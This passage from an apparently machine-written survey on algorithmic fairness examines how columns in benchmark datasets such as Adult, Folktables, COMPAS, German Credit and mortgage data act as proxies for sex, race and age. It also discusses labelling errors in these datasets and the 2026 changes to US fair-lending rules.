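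### What coarse categories hide

How much a column reveals about a protected attribute also depends on how finely it divides people. Merging categories never adds information about the attribute, and it loses some unless the merged categories have the same mix of groups. Suppose a file has 1,000 nurses, of whom 900 are women, and 1,000 mechanics, of whom 100 are women. Guessing the more common sex in each job is right 90 per cent of the time. Merging both jobs into "skilled workers" reduces that to 50 per cent.

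Le Quy and colleagues reduced the six values of Adult's relationship column to "married" and "other" to keep their Bayesian network small. Based on Weerts and colleagues' counts, this merger lowers the column's mutual information with sex from 0.271 to 0.103 nats, or from 43 to 16 per cent of the maximum. Most of the remaining information is due to Adult having more husbands than wives. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the merger would remove nearly everything the column reveals about sex.

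Researchers also merge occupations into fewer categories. Le Quy and colleagues reduced Adult's 14 occupations to office work, heavy work and other. They split KDD Census-Income's 47 occupation codes into those up to 10 and those above 10, which groups jobs by their place in a list. *Where to Intervene?* groups the detailed occupation codes in Folktables data for Utah in 2018 into six categories. These choices make computation easier, but any measure of how well occupation predicts sex then depends on the grouping as much as on the jobs.

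However, more detailed occupation codes can make the measurement less accurate. The census survey behind Folktables has several hundred codes, and the Utah file has 16,337 people, which leaves a few dozen people per code on average and far fewer in the rarer jobs. Small categories look lopsided by chance, which raises the estimated mutual information. The nationwide income file for 2018 has 1,664,500 people (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021, *Retiring Adult*) and could support the detailed codes much better.

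### Native country: near certainty for a few

Native country is the strongest proxy for race among Adult's columns, but for most people, knowing it hardly changes the prediction of their race. Sharma's results for individual countries show why.

| Country of birth | People | Group | Group's share of these people | Group's share of the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,832 | White | 87.8% | 85.5% |
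| Philippines | 295 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| India | 151 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 82.1% | 3.1% |
| China | 122 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Japan | 92 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.6% | 3.1% |
| Jamaica | 106 | Black | 92.5% | 9.6% |
| Haiti | 75 | Black | 96.0% | 9.6% |
| Ecuador | 45 | Other | 26.7% | 0.8% |

Ninety per cent of the people in Adult were born in the United States, and for them the native-country column raises the probability of being white by about two percentage points. The test flagged 13 countries for at least one racial group, but only about 1,300 people, 2.7 per cent of the dataset, were born in them. The strength of the evidence also varies among these countries. Ecuador, for example, was flagged for "Other" because that category is rare in the dataset, although only 27 per cent of the people born there belong to it.

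Native country also identifies some groups far better than others. About 880 Asian and Pacific Islander people in the file, nearly three-fifths of that group, were born in the flagged countries. Only about 170 Black people, fewer than 4 per cent of that group, were born in Jamaica or Haiti, because 4,269 were born in the United States. No country singles out white people or American Indians. An auditor worried about how a model treats Black applicants would learn little from native country's top score for race.

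Native country also differs legally from relationship. Weerts and colleagues cite *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person's country of birth alone cannot justify a general presumption about their ethnic origin. They doubt that a court would treat native country as inextricably linked to race, even where everyone in the data from a given country belongs to one group.

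Le Quy and colleagues reduced native country to "US" and "non-US". Based on the published counts, this lowers its mutual information with race from 0.094 to about 0.04 nats, because it puts people from Vietnam and Germany in the same category.

### Do the findings carry over to Folktables?

The similarly named columns in Folktables' income task hold different information. The Census Bureau's codebook for the 2018 survey gives "husband/wife" a single code, so relationship no longer reveals the sex of married people. Marital status should also be a weaker proxy, since the sample no longer has eight husbands for every wife. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) reports an even split between men and women in the 2018 data for California. Occupation has several hundred categories instead of 14, so it is the column most likely to be the strongest proxy for sex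 in Folktables, though this is an inference from how the columns are built, not a measurement.

Ceccon and colleagues report a low AUC for predicting race in Folktables, but they used the employment task, which has no occupation column and records only whether a person was born in the United States. The income task includes both occupation and place of birth, so a classifier trained on its columns would probably predict race better.

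The racial mix has also changed. The California data are 62 per cent white, 17 per cent Asian and 5 per cent Black, while Adult is 86 per cent white, 3 per cent Asian and 10 per cent Black. The entropy of race is roughly 1.1 nats in the California data, about twice that in Adult. A column that scored the same in the California data as native country does in Adult would remove only about 8 per cent of the uncertainty about race, so raw scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

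In Adult, education has the lowest score for race of the six columns. In the 2018 California data, however, where education has 24 levels, Sharma found that the lowest levels point to people recorded as "some other race", a category that mostly Hispanic respondents choose. People in this category make up 11.7 per cent of the file and, by a cautious estimate, at least 29 per cent of those without a high-school diploma.

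This finding is much weaker than the ones about husbands or people born in China. Sharma lowered the required Bayes factor from 19 to 3 for this test, which reduced the threshold from about 72 per cent to 28 per cent, and schooling passed it narrowly. Low schooling is evidence about race in California, but it would be a poor way to pick out members of this group, because around seven in ten Californians in the data without a diploma belong to other groups.

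Schooling also helps predict income. Deleting it lowered the AUC of Sharma's income classifier from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma then tried adding a correction to each person's schooling value, computed from their other features. One version cut the largest group share from 0.29 to 0.16 and avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion. However, the classifier also receives the other features, so in principle it can compute the correction and subtract it. The correction therefore reduces what the schooling column reveals on its own, but not what the full set of columns reveals.

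How a model uses these columns also depends on the income threshold. Ding and colleagues rebuilt most of Adult from the original survey records and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income in 1994, but the 89th among women and the 88th among Black people. In Adult, 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn more than that, so any column that separates the sexes helps to predict the outcome. By 2018, $50,000 was a lower percentile, and about 37 per cent of people in the nationwide Folktables file earned more. The threshold doesn't change how well occupation or relationship predicts a protected attribute such as sex, but it does change how much that information helps a model predict income.

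Ding and colleagues also compared models across states and years. Gaps between groups varied greatly from state to state, and a model trained in one state could be more or less fair in another. Over time, the gaps were more stable than accuracy. This mildly supports carrying results from one year to the next, but the data cover only 2014 to 2018, and the comparison is of models' predictions, not of how well a column reveals sex or race. It therefore cannot show that a ranking of proxies from 1994 still holds.

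## Criminal-justice data: prior counts, age and race

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that Northpointe, now equivant, sells to American courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In fairness research, the name usually refers to a dataset that ProPublica built in 2016 to check the tool. ProPublica obtained the scores of 11,757 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. It matched the scores with court and jail records and looked for new arrests up to the end of March 2016. The file includes each person's age, sex, race, juvenile record, number of prior offences, degree of current charge (felony or misdemeanour) and COMPAS score.

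A paper about "COMPAS" may be about any of three things:

- **The risk score** is Northpointe's own output. Staff complete a questionnaire with the defendant, usually on the day of jailing or the day after, and a secret formula turns some of the answers into a score.
- **The two-year label** records whether the police arrested the person again within two years. Northpointe had no part in producing it.
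- **Researchers' models** are trained on ProPublica's columns to predict that label. Most benchmark results concern these models, and a racial gap in one of them is not evidence about Northpointe's score.

The three sometimes mix. Among the eight columns from which Ceccon and colleagues predicted race, for example, was Northpointe's risk category.

### Which defendants are in the file

Most users of the dataset have inherited a flaw in its two-year label. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, points out that nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two years by the time the arrest records ended. ProPublica dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. Its two-year file of 7,214 people therefore includes 998 rearrested people who should have been dropped. Removing them lowers the rearrest rate from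 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

| | ProPublica's file (7,214 people) | Corrected file (6,216 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Rearrest rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Rearrest rate among Black defendants scored 5 or more | 63% | 55% |
| Rearrest rate among white defendants scored 5 or more | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
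| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The correction does not change the *false positive rate*, the share of people with no new arrest who had scored 5 or more, because it removes nobody from that group. ProPublica's best-known finding is based on this rate, so it still holds. The correction lowers the rearrest rates among high scorers, on which Northpointe based its defence, by eight to ten percentage points and widens the racial gap in them from four points to six.

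Few researchers use the corrected file. Le Quy and colleagues follow ProPublica's cleaning rule, which drops people whose recorded charge date is more than 30 days from the assessment. That leaves 6,172 people, which is close to Barenstein's 6,216 only by coincidence. The rearrest rate in their version is still inflated, at about 45 per cent.

The error probably has little effect on how well the columns predict race. Barenstein's tables imply that 557 of the 998 extra people are Black and 322 white, a slightly higher Black share than in the rest of the file. Their risk scores are similar to those of the other people with new arrests. The error matters more for any measure that uses the label, including a model's accuracy and the racial gap in recorded outcomes.

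### How much age and prior record reveal about race

Black defendants in the file tend to be younger than white defendants and to have longer criminal records. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) gives a median age at assessment of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

Still, Ceccon and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.69 when predicting race, which suggests that the groups overlap a great deal. The number of prior offences is only one of the eight columns they used, so it is unlikely to do better alone. A long record is some evidence of a defendant's race, but guesses based on it would often be wrong.

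Khodadadian and colleagues tried to rank the columns. They kept 3,247 Black and 2,087 white defendants and five features, and sorted age, prior offences and length of stay in jail into three bands each. Their discrimination score for a set of features multiplies three quantities:

1. the information about rearrest that the features and race both hold;
2. the information that the features hold about race;
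3. the information that the features hold about race among people with the same outcome.

One score is each feature's contribution, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added. A separate accuracy score, averaged the same way, measures the information about rearrest that would be lost without the feature.

| Feature | Discrimination score (millionths) | Accuracy score (hundredths) |
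|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.09 | 1.79 |
| Prior offences | 5.05 | 3.61 |
| Length of stay | 2.31 | 1.83 |
| Sex | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 1.39 | 0.17 |

Age and prior offences appear to be the strongest proxies, and charge degree the weakest. Khodadadian and colleagues trained a classifier leaving out one feature at a time, and its predictions for the two groups differed least without age or without prior offences.

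The ranking measures more than proxy capacity, however. A feature that identified race perfectly but had no connection with rearrest would score zero. Multiplying three quantities also stretches the differences, so a feature 1.6 times as informative as another on all three would score about four times as high, which is roughly the gap between age and charge degree. The table is therefore better evidence for the order of the features than for how much more one reveals than another. Prior offences are especially hard to deal with because they are the second-strongest proxy and by far the most useful predictor.

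A police dataset from Chicago also suggests that such columns are only weakly associated with race. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, studied the Strategic Subject List, which estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Its eight inputs include age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. They fitted a linear model that reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the scores, then searched for weighted combinations of its inputs that were associated with race. Among 290,085 Black and white people, no combination with a noticeable influence on the score had a squared correlation with race as high as 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gang membership was more closely associated with race than any other input, including previous arrests.

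### Communities and Crime

The same search gave a very different result on Communities and Crime, where each row is a town or other community. Yeom and colleagues deleted the columns that directly measure race and those with missing values, which left 90. They defined the protected attribute as the Black percentage of residents minus the white percentage, and trained a linear model to predict the violent crime rate. The column most closely associated with this attribute had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, and a weighted combination of 58 columns reached at least 0.85.

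These figures, unlike the AUC of 0.985 for the same dataset, do not depend on columns that state racial percentages. Yeom and colleagues also found that the model's predictions were more closely associated with race (0.65) than the actual crime rates were (0.48). Exempting any one column made little difference, because related columns could form a proxy nearly as strong.

Le Quy and colleagues found that two columns were linked directly to both race and crime: the share of children living with two parents and the share born to parents who never married. They also reported that 115 of the 122 "high-crime" communities were "Black". With the usual 0.06 cut-off, that label does not mean most residents are Black.

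Proxies can be much stronger in Communities and Crime than in COMPAS because averaging over thousands of residents removes the differences between individuals. Suppose that in every town 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have some trait. In large towns, the share of residents with the trait then rises with the first group's share of the population, and either share can be calculated almost exactly from the other. But guessing one resident's group from the trait would be right only 60 per cent of the time if the groups were equal in size. The dataset's columns therefore reveal a great deal about a community's racial make-up but may reveal little about any one resident's race.

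### Is a criminal record a fair predictor or a record of policing?

Some researchers treat the number of prior offences as a legitimate predictor even though it differs between racial groups. Le Quy and colleagues found that the rearrest rate rises with the number of priors and is close to 100 per cent above 27. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predict as well as complicated ones. Yeom and colleagues give prior convictions as an example of a feature that a police model might be allowed to use even if one racial group has more of them.

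Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp made the best-known empirical case for this view in a 2016 study of federal offenders that used a different risk tool. Black offenders had higher average scores than white offenders, and criminal history accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is a *mediator* between race and future arrest, meaning a variable through which one affects the other, rather than a proxy for race. Causal decompositions of COMPAS address a similar question. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since a mediator that can be used to partly infer race is still a proxy in the broad sense. The finding also doesn't explain why the groups' criminal records differ.

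Other researchers think that the records differ partly because the police treat the groups differently. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise the use of COMPAS as a benchmark without regard to the complexities of criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their objections to the data:

- rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending;
- there is no reliable ground truth against which to correct the measurement error;
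- race itself is recorded with error;
- the other columns carry racial bias too;
- the way people enter the dataset distorts it.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a "prior". Rudin and colleagues count prior charges, while Le Quy and colleagues describe their column as offences in one place and convictions in another. The distinction matters because charges depend more than convictions on decisions by police and prosecutors.

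The COMPAS data cannot show whether prior counts are a fair predictor, because both prior counts and the rearrest label depend on police arrests. Suppose that people in two groups each commit ten offences in the past and five in the next two years, but an offence leads to arrest 10 per cent of the time in one group and 20 per cent in the other. The first group will average one prior arrest and 0.5 future arrests, and the second will average two prior arrests and one future arrest. A model that predicted half a future arrest for each prior arrest would be equally accurate for both groups when tested against the rearrest label, yet it would assign the second group twice the risk for the same behaviour. Good prediction of rearrest is therefore weak evidence that prior counts are fair. The example does not show that policing in Broward County worked this way, only that the data would look much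 the same if it had.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of biased labels by taking Black defendants in the COMPAS training data who had no new arrest and changing their label to "rearrested", in steps up to all of them. They then compared how often the model was right about white and Black defendants who truly had no new arrest. The gap between the two groups was 0.17 with the original labels and 0.15 with every such label changed. Relabelling the disadvantaged communities in Communities and Crime in the same way doubled the gap, from 0.33 to 0.67. The gap probably did not grow in COMPAS because a model that cannot easily tell the groups apart learns to predict rearrest more often for both. This is somewhat reassuring about the racial gap in models trained on COMPAS, but not about their accuracy. The experiment also left the prior counts unchanged, whereas unequal policing would distort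 both the prior counts and the label.

### The dispute over Northpointe's score

ProPublica's main evidence of bias was the gap in false positive rates, which were 45 per cent for Black defendants and 24 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest in either group. Both statements are roughly true of the data. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that when groups have different rearrest rates, a tool cannot equalise both measures at once. The common conclusion that the false-positive gap would disappear if the rearrest rates were equal assumes that the recorded rates are accurate.

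Rudin and colleagues showed that predicting rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, gives a false positive rate about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because more of the Black defendants are young. That is about half the 21-point gap for the COMPAS score. In their abstract, they call the age rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, which their results do not support. They also cite earlier work in which a simple model using both age and prior offences did match the COMPAS gap.

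ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a regression to compare Black and white defendants of the same sex with similar ages, prior offences and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77 per cent more likely to get one for violent reoffending. ProPublica presented this difference as the effect of race, isolated from criminal history. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

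Race is not among the inputs that Northpointe's documentation lists. What the two sides dispute is whether the score differs by race among people with the same age and record, and if so why. Rudin and colleagues argued that the regression could not answer this because it assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age. They worked out the real pattern as follows:

1. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. Someone with no earlier record, whose first arrest came at their current age, should therefore have about the lowest score possible for that age.
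2. If one plots everyone's score against age, the lower edge of the plot should then show the effect of age alone.
3. That edge turned out to be a curve. The general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50 and by 0.021 after that.

A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest defendants, who are disproportionately Black, so a regression may attribute the shortfall to race. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of a straight line, so this criticism does not apply to it exactly. But the bands have a similar weakness, because the regression treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age, while the score on the estimated curve falls by about 0.8 points over that range.

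Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, by between 1.5 and 3 per cent across all eight comparisons. For a linear model of the general score, the error fell from 0.572 to 0.562. They concluded that the score has "at most weak dependence on race" once one accounts for age and criminal history.

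However, a small improvement in error can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. If race entered the linear model as a single yes-or-no column, cutting the error from 0.572 to 0.562 would require an average difference of at least 0.2 points between the groups. Among people under 33, the score changes by that much over nearly four years of age. Whether this effect counts as weak is a matter of judgement, and models that imitate the score equally well also vary in how important race appears.

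The other replies to ProPublica do not settle the question. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias. Barenstein notes that Flores and his colleagues used the file with the 998 extra people, so the rearrest rates in their charts are too high. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) measured how strongly the score varies with each column. It found that the score depends on age and prior offences and hardly at all on race, but that race did influence the errors (the differences between the scores and actual rearrests).

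That result agrees with Rudin and colleagues about race but not about criminal history. After they removed the effect of age, the criminal-history columns explained surprisingly little of the general score. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 40 prior charges who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suggest several explanations, including errors in the public data or the score's inputs, or a heavy reliance on questions about people's social and economic circumstances.

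Critics had described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. This is consistent with the breakdown by Rudin and colleagues, in which the general score uses two age variables and 26 other items: four on criminal involvement, 12 on work and education, and 10 on substance abuse. The public data cover only the four on criminal involvement. The racial difference that remains after accounting for age and record could come from the other 22, but nobody can check this without the answers, which the company has not released.

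## Lending data: credit history, income and employment

German Credit is the lending dataset that fairness researchers use most. Its documentation gives the wrong meanings for three of the four codes in the column that combines sex and marital status. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published the correct ones in 2019.

| Code | Borrowers | Old documentation | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
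| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Married, divorced or separated women | Women who are or were married, and single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Papers that derive "sex" by treating everyone with code 2 as a woman and everyone else as a man misclassify all 92 single women as men. Nearly four-fifths of the people they count as men are married or widowed men.

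If the column stays among the features, a classifier can recover this "sex" label exactly, because the label was computed from the column. Splitting the column into sex and marital status and deleting only sex does not help under the old codes, where each marital category applies to only one sex ("single", for example, applies only to men). Whether the other columns reveal the label matters only if the researcher deletes the whole column.

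Grabowicz and colleagues also measured correlations in German Credit. They loaded the file with a common software library that follows the old codes, and kept only the numerical columns. Age and number of dependents had the strongest correlations with sex, but the file has only seven numerical columns. The ranking leaves out credit history, housing and length of employment, which the file stores as categories. The two correlations are also what one would expect if the sex label mostly reflects marriage, since married and widowed men tend to be older than bachelors and to have more people to support. The result is therefore weak evidence that age or dependents would reveal a borrower's sex in a file that recorded it properly.

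### What a thousand borrowers can show about age

Age has its own column, so the results for it are more trustworthy, but the sample is small. Ceccon and colleagues' AUC of 0.79 for age is an average over ten test sets, each with only about 19 borrowers aged 25 or younger. Moving a single young borrower from the top of the classifier's ranking to the bottom lowers a test set's AUC by 1/19, or about 0.05.

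Averaging ten runs reduces the variation from random splits, but all ten use the same 1,000 people. By a standard approximation, an AUC based on all 190 young and 810 older borrowers has a standard error of about 0.02. The true AUC for the bank's customers could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.83, without accounting for what a classifier trained on more people might learn. This estimate is precise enough to place German Credit between COMPAS and Adult, but not to compare two methods whose scores differ by 0.02.

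Measurements of unfairness are even noisier, because they split the young borrowers into good and bad risks. In this dataset 73 per cent of borrowers over 25 are good risks, against 58 per cent of the younger ones, which leaves about 11 young good risks in each test set. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much more often a model recognised good risks among older borrowers than among younger ones. The gap was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten runs. Classifying one young good risk differently changes the gap by about 0.09.

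The same problem hid the effect of deliberately added bias. Relabelling four-fifths of the young good risks in the training data as bad risks raised the average gap from 0.07 to 0.22, but the increase was not statistically significant. It became significant only when all of them were relabelled. A method that seems to reduce age bias on German Credit by a few points in a handful of runs may have had no effect.

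### Mortgage applications

American mortgage data are larger and record race directly. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to report information on individual loans, and the public files now cover millions of applications a year. They include the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income and the lender's decision. For most of their history, however, the files lacked the applicant's credit history and debts, so they showed that lenders rejected Black applicants more often but not whether the factors lenders consider explained the difference.

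The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing data for one city by asking lenders for 38 further facts about applications from 1990, including credit history, debt relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Alicia Munnell and colleagues published the analysis, which used about 3,000 applications, in 1996. Lenders turned down about 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white applicants. Adding the extra features to the regression reduced this gap from 18 percentage points to about 8.

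The study was about discrimination, but it also implies that credit history and debt carry some information about an applicant's race, because adding features can shrink the gap only if they are related to both race and the lenders' decisions. The regression does not show how much information they carry. Features only modestly related to race could account for ten points if lenders gave them a lot of weight.

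In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis simulated algorithmic loan pricing on mortgage data. Gillis concluded that checking a model's inputs is no safeguard, because a flexible machine-learning model can combine many permitted features into a stand-in for race, even after race and a few obvious proxies are removed.

Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). They predicted default on American mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the change. A more complex model could produce this result in two ways:

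- **Triangulation:** the model works out a borrower's group from a combination of features and uses it.
- **Flexibility:** the model fits the true relationship between a feature and default more closely, which can change the average prediction for one group more than for another.

A more flexible model can widen the gap in predicted risk between racial groups without using a proxy for race. Suppose that the risk of default climbs steeply at low incomes and levels off at high ones. A straight line fitted to this curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. If one group's incomes are more spread out, a model that follows the curve will predict a higher average risk for that group than the line does, even if the model cannot tell the groups apart. Fuster and colleagues attributed the wider differences in interest rates mainly to flexibility. Gillis is right that a model can reconstruct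 race from mortgage features, but a gap that widens when a lender adopts a better model is poor evidence that the model has done so.

### Credit-card default in Taiwan

The third common lending dataset describes 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank in 2005. I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien published it in 2009. It records each customer's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, with six months of bills, payments and late payments. The outcome is whether the customer defaulted the following month. Sex is the usual protected attribute, and the gap in default rates is small, with 24.2 per cent of the 11,888 men and 20.8 per cent of the 18,112 women defaulting.

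The columns that reveal sex in Adult reveal almost nothing about it in this dataset. Women are 62 per cent of the married customers and 59 per cent of the single ones. The mutual information between marital status and sex, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.0005 nats. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the maximum, compared with 18 per cent in Adult, which supports the suspicion that Adult's figure is high because of who is in the sample. Among the personal columns, age has the strongest correlation with sex, at only about 0.09, and the correlation for credit limit is 0.02. The 18 monthly columns could still reveal more in combination.

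Weak proxies make it harder for a model without a sex column to treat men and women differently, and harder for an auditor to find out whether it does. Banks often do not record the protected attribute, so the auditor has to infer it from the same columns. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approaches. An auditor can assign each customer to the most likely group and compare approval rates, but this tends to exaggerate the gap. Weighting each customer by the estimated probability of belonging to each group reduces the error if the probabilities are accurate. Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2020 that auditors cannot reliably estimate the gap when their columns predict neither the group nor the model's decisions well.

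Fabris, Esuli and their co-workers assume an auditor inside the company who has every feature the model uses. They estimate each group's share of the people the model accepts and of those it rejects, rather than classifying individuals. In their experiments, this gave precise estimates of the gap even when the same information predicted individuals' groups poorly. A low attribute-prediction AUC therefore makes an audit harder but does not rule it out.

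### How lenders sort features

The benchmark results don't establish which features a lender should use. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending in the United States, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Interviewees described a two-part review of each feature. Staff first ask whether it is a protected characteristic or has no intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then check statistically whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". One regulator had seen institutions keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Models may not use red features, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

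Credit scores differ between racial groups but are usually acceptable, and according to Sharma, qualitative reviews have accepted such features. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites a Federal Reserve definition that could justify this, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its link to a protected group. This is close to the narrower view of proxies described earlier. Under this definition, a credit score is not a proxy for race if, among applicants of the same race, those with lower scores default more often.

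Length of credit history is more doubtful because older people have had more time to build one, so a long history is evidence of age. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers under 30 default and 4 per cent of older ones, whatever the length of their credit histories. A long history would predict repayment in the population as a whole but not within either age group, making it a pure proxy for age. In practice, history probably carries some information of its own, such as how a person coped with past debts, so lenders have to judge how much of its predictive power comes from age. Sharma suggests trimming the longest histories so that they no longer identify older people.

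Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested credit-scoring features against this definition in 2012 by linking a national sample of credit records to demographic data. They found no evidence that the features acted as surrogates for race or sex, but some evidence that they did for age. Features drawn from people's credit histories slightly lowered the scores of older people and raised those of the young. These findings support how lenders usually sort these two features. But scores can still be less accurate for some groups. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that they are noisier for minority borrowers.

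Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on the outcome being predicted. The same feature can be a proxy in a model of default and an ordinary predictor in a model of fraud, so a bank cannot classify it once for all its models. Measuring proxy capacity instead, as Sharma's local test does, avoids this problem, but it would also flag some features that lenders have good reason to keep.

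Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discount income because it comes from part-time work or a pension. Part-time income is more common among women, and pension income among older people. Lenders also may not consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing in their own name, a rule from when a couple's telephone was often listed under the husband's name. A statistically sound scoring system may use age itself, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

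For most features, however, lenders have little guidance on how strong a link with a protected group is too strong. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. An engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that. Lenders may therefore not test length of credit history, even if it is a possible proxy.

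Many banks keep demographic data from the staff who build models, for fear that someone will use it in one. Those staff cannot check for themselves whether a feature is a proxy, and they sometimes have to change a model without learning why. One institution gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias without showing anyone's race, but limited how many times they could run it. Its lawyer explained that a modeller who could test 150 versions of a model might infer the demographic data from the results.

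Checking features one at a time also misses what they reveal in combination. The law firm Relman Colfax independently monitored the lending model at Upstart, Sharma's employer, for several years. The firm found no quantitative evidence that any variable in an earlier version was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but found that approval rates were lower for Black applicants. Checking each feature separately cannot show whether several features jointly revealed race or whether the groups differed in features that legitimately predict repayment.

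### American rules since 2026

Until 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", which Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes. If a neutral-looking policy put a protected group at a disadvantage, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need that no less harmful policy could reasonably meet. A lender could therefore break the rule without meaning to discriminate, whether or not the feature responsible was technically a proxy.

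In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The bureau now holds that the Act does not cover unintended effects. Under this reading, a neutral-looking criterion breaks the law only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. When the bureau proposed the change, it said the Act would still protect consumers from policies that lenders adopt "as proxies for intentional discrimination", according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*.

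This is narrower than any definition of a proxy in the research literature. Mutual information, the attribute-prediction AUC and Sharma's test all measure what a feature reveals, and none of them can show why a lender chose it. A feature can also be a proxy by accident under the Federal Reserve's definition. A strong statistical link might still be evidence of intent, especially if the lender's own review had flagged the feature and the lender kept it in the model without a good explanation.

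The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Federal protection against disparate impact is therefore weakest where lenders generally do not record race and outsiders have no equivalent of the HMDA files to check for gaps. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lending, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

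The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. A suit in the District of Columbia seeks to vacate it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact, so a lender that stops testing its features because the bureau no longer asks it to could still lose a private lawsuit.

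## Law-school and health-survey data

Researchers use the name "Law School" for two different datasets. One follows students who entered American law schools in autumn 1991 up to the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The other contains applications to law schools from 2005 to 2007.

The 1991 data come from the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, the standard entrance test. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports that they cover 163 of the 172 accredited schools and about 23,000 of the 40,000 students who started that year, while *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) reports over 27,000 students, or 70 per cent of the intake. Students stated their race and family background in a questionnaire when they entered. Linda Wightman published the study in 1998. Fairness researchers mostly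 use cleaned copies with 20,000 to 23,000 students.

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, 2025) describe the other dataset as more than 100,000 applications, with test scores, undergraduate grades, race, gender and residency status. Their link for it appears to lead to Wightman's study. They left the dataset out of their experiments because they could not find a public copy.

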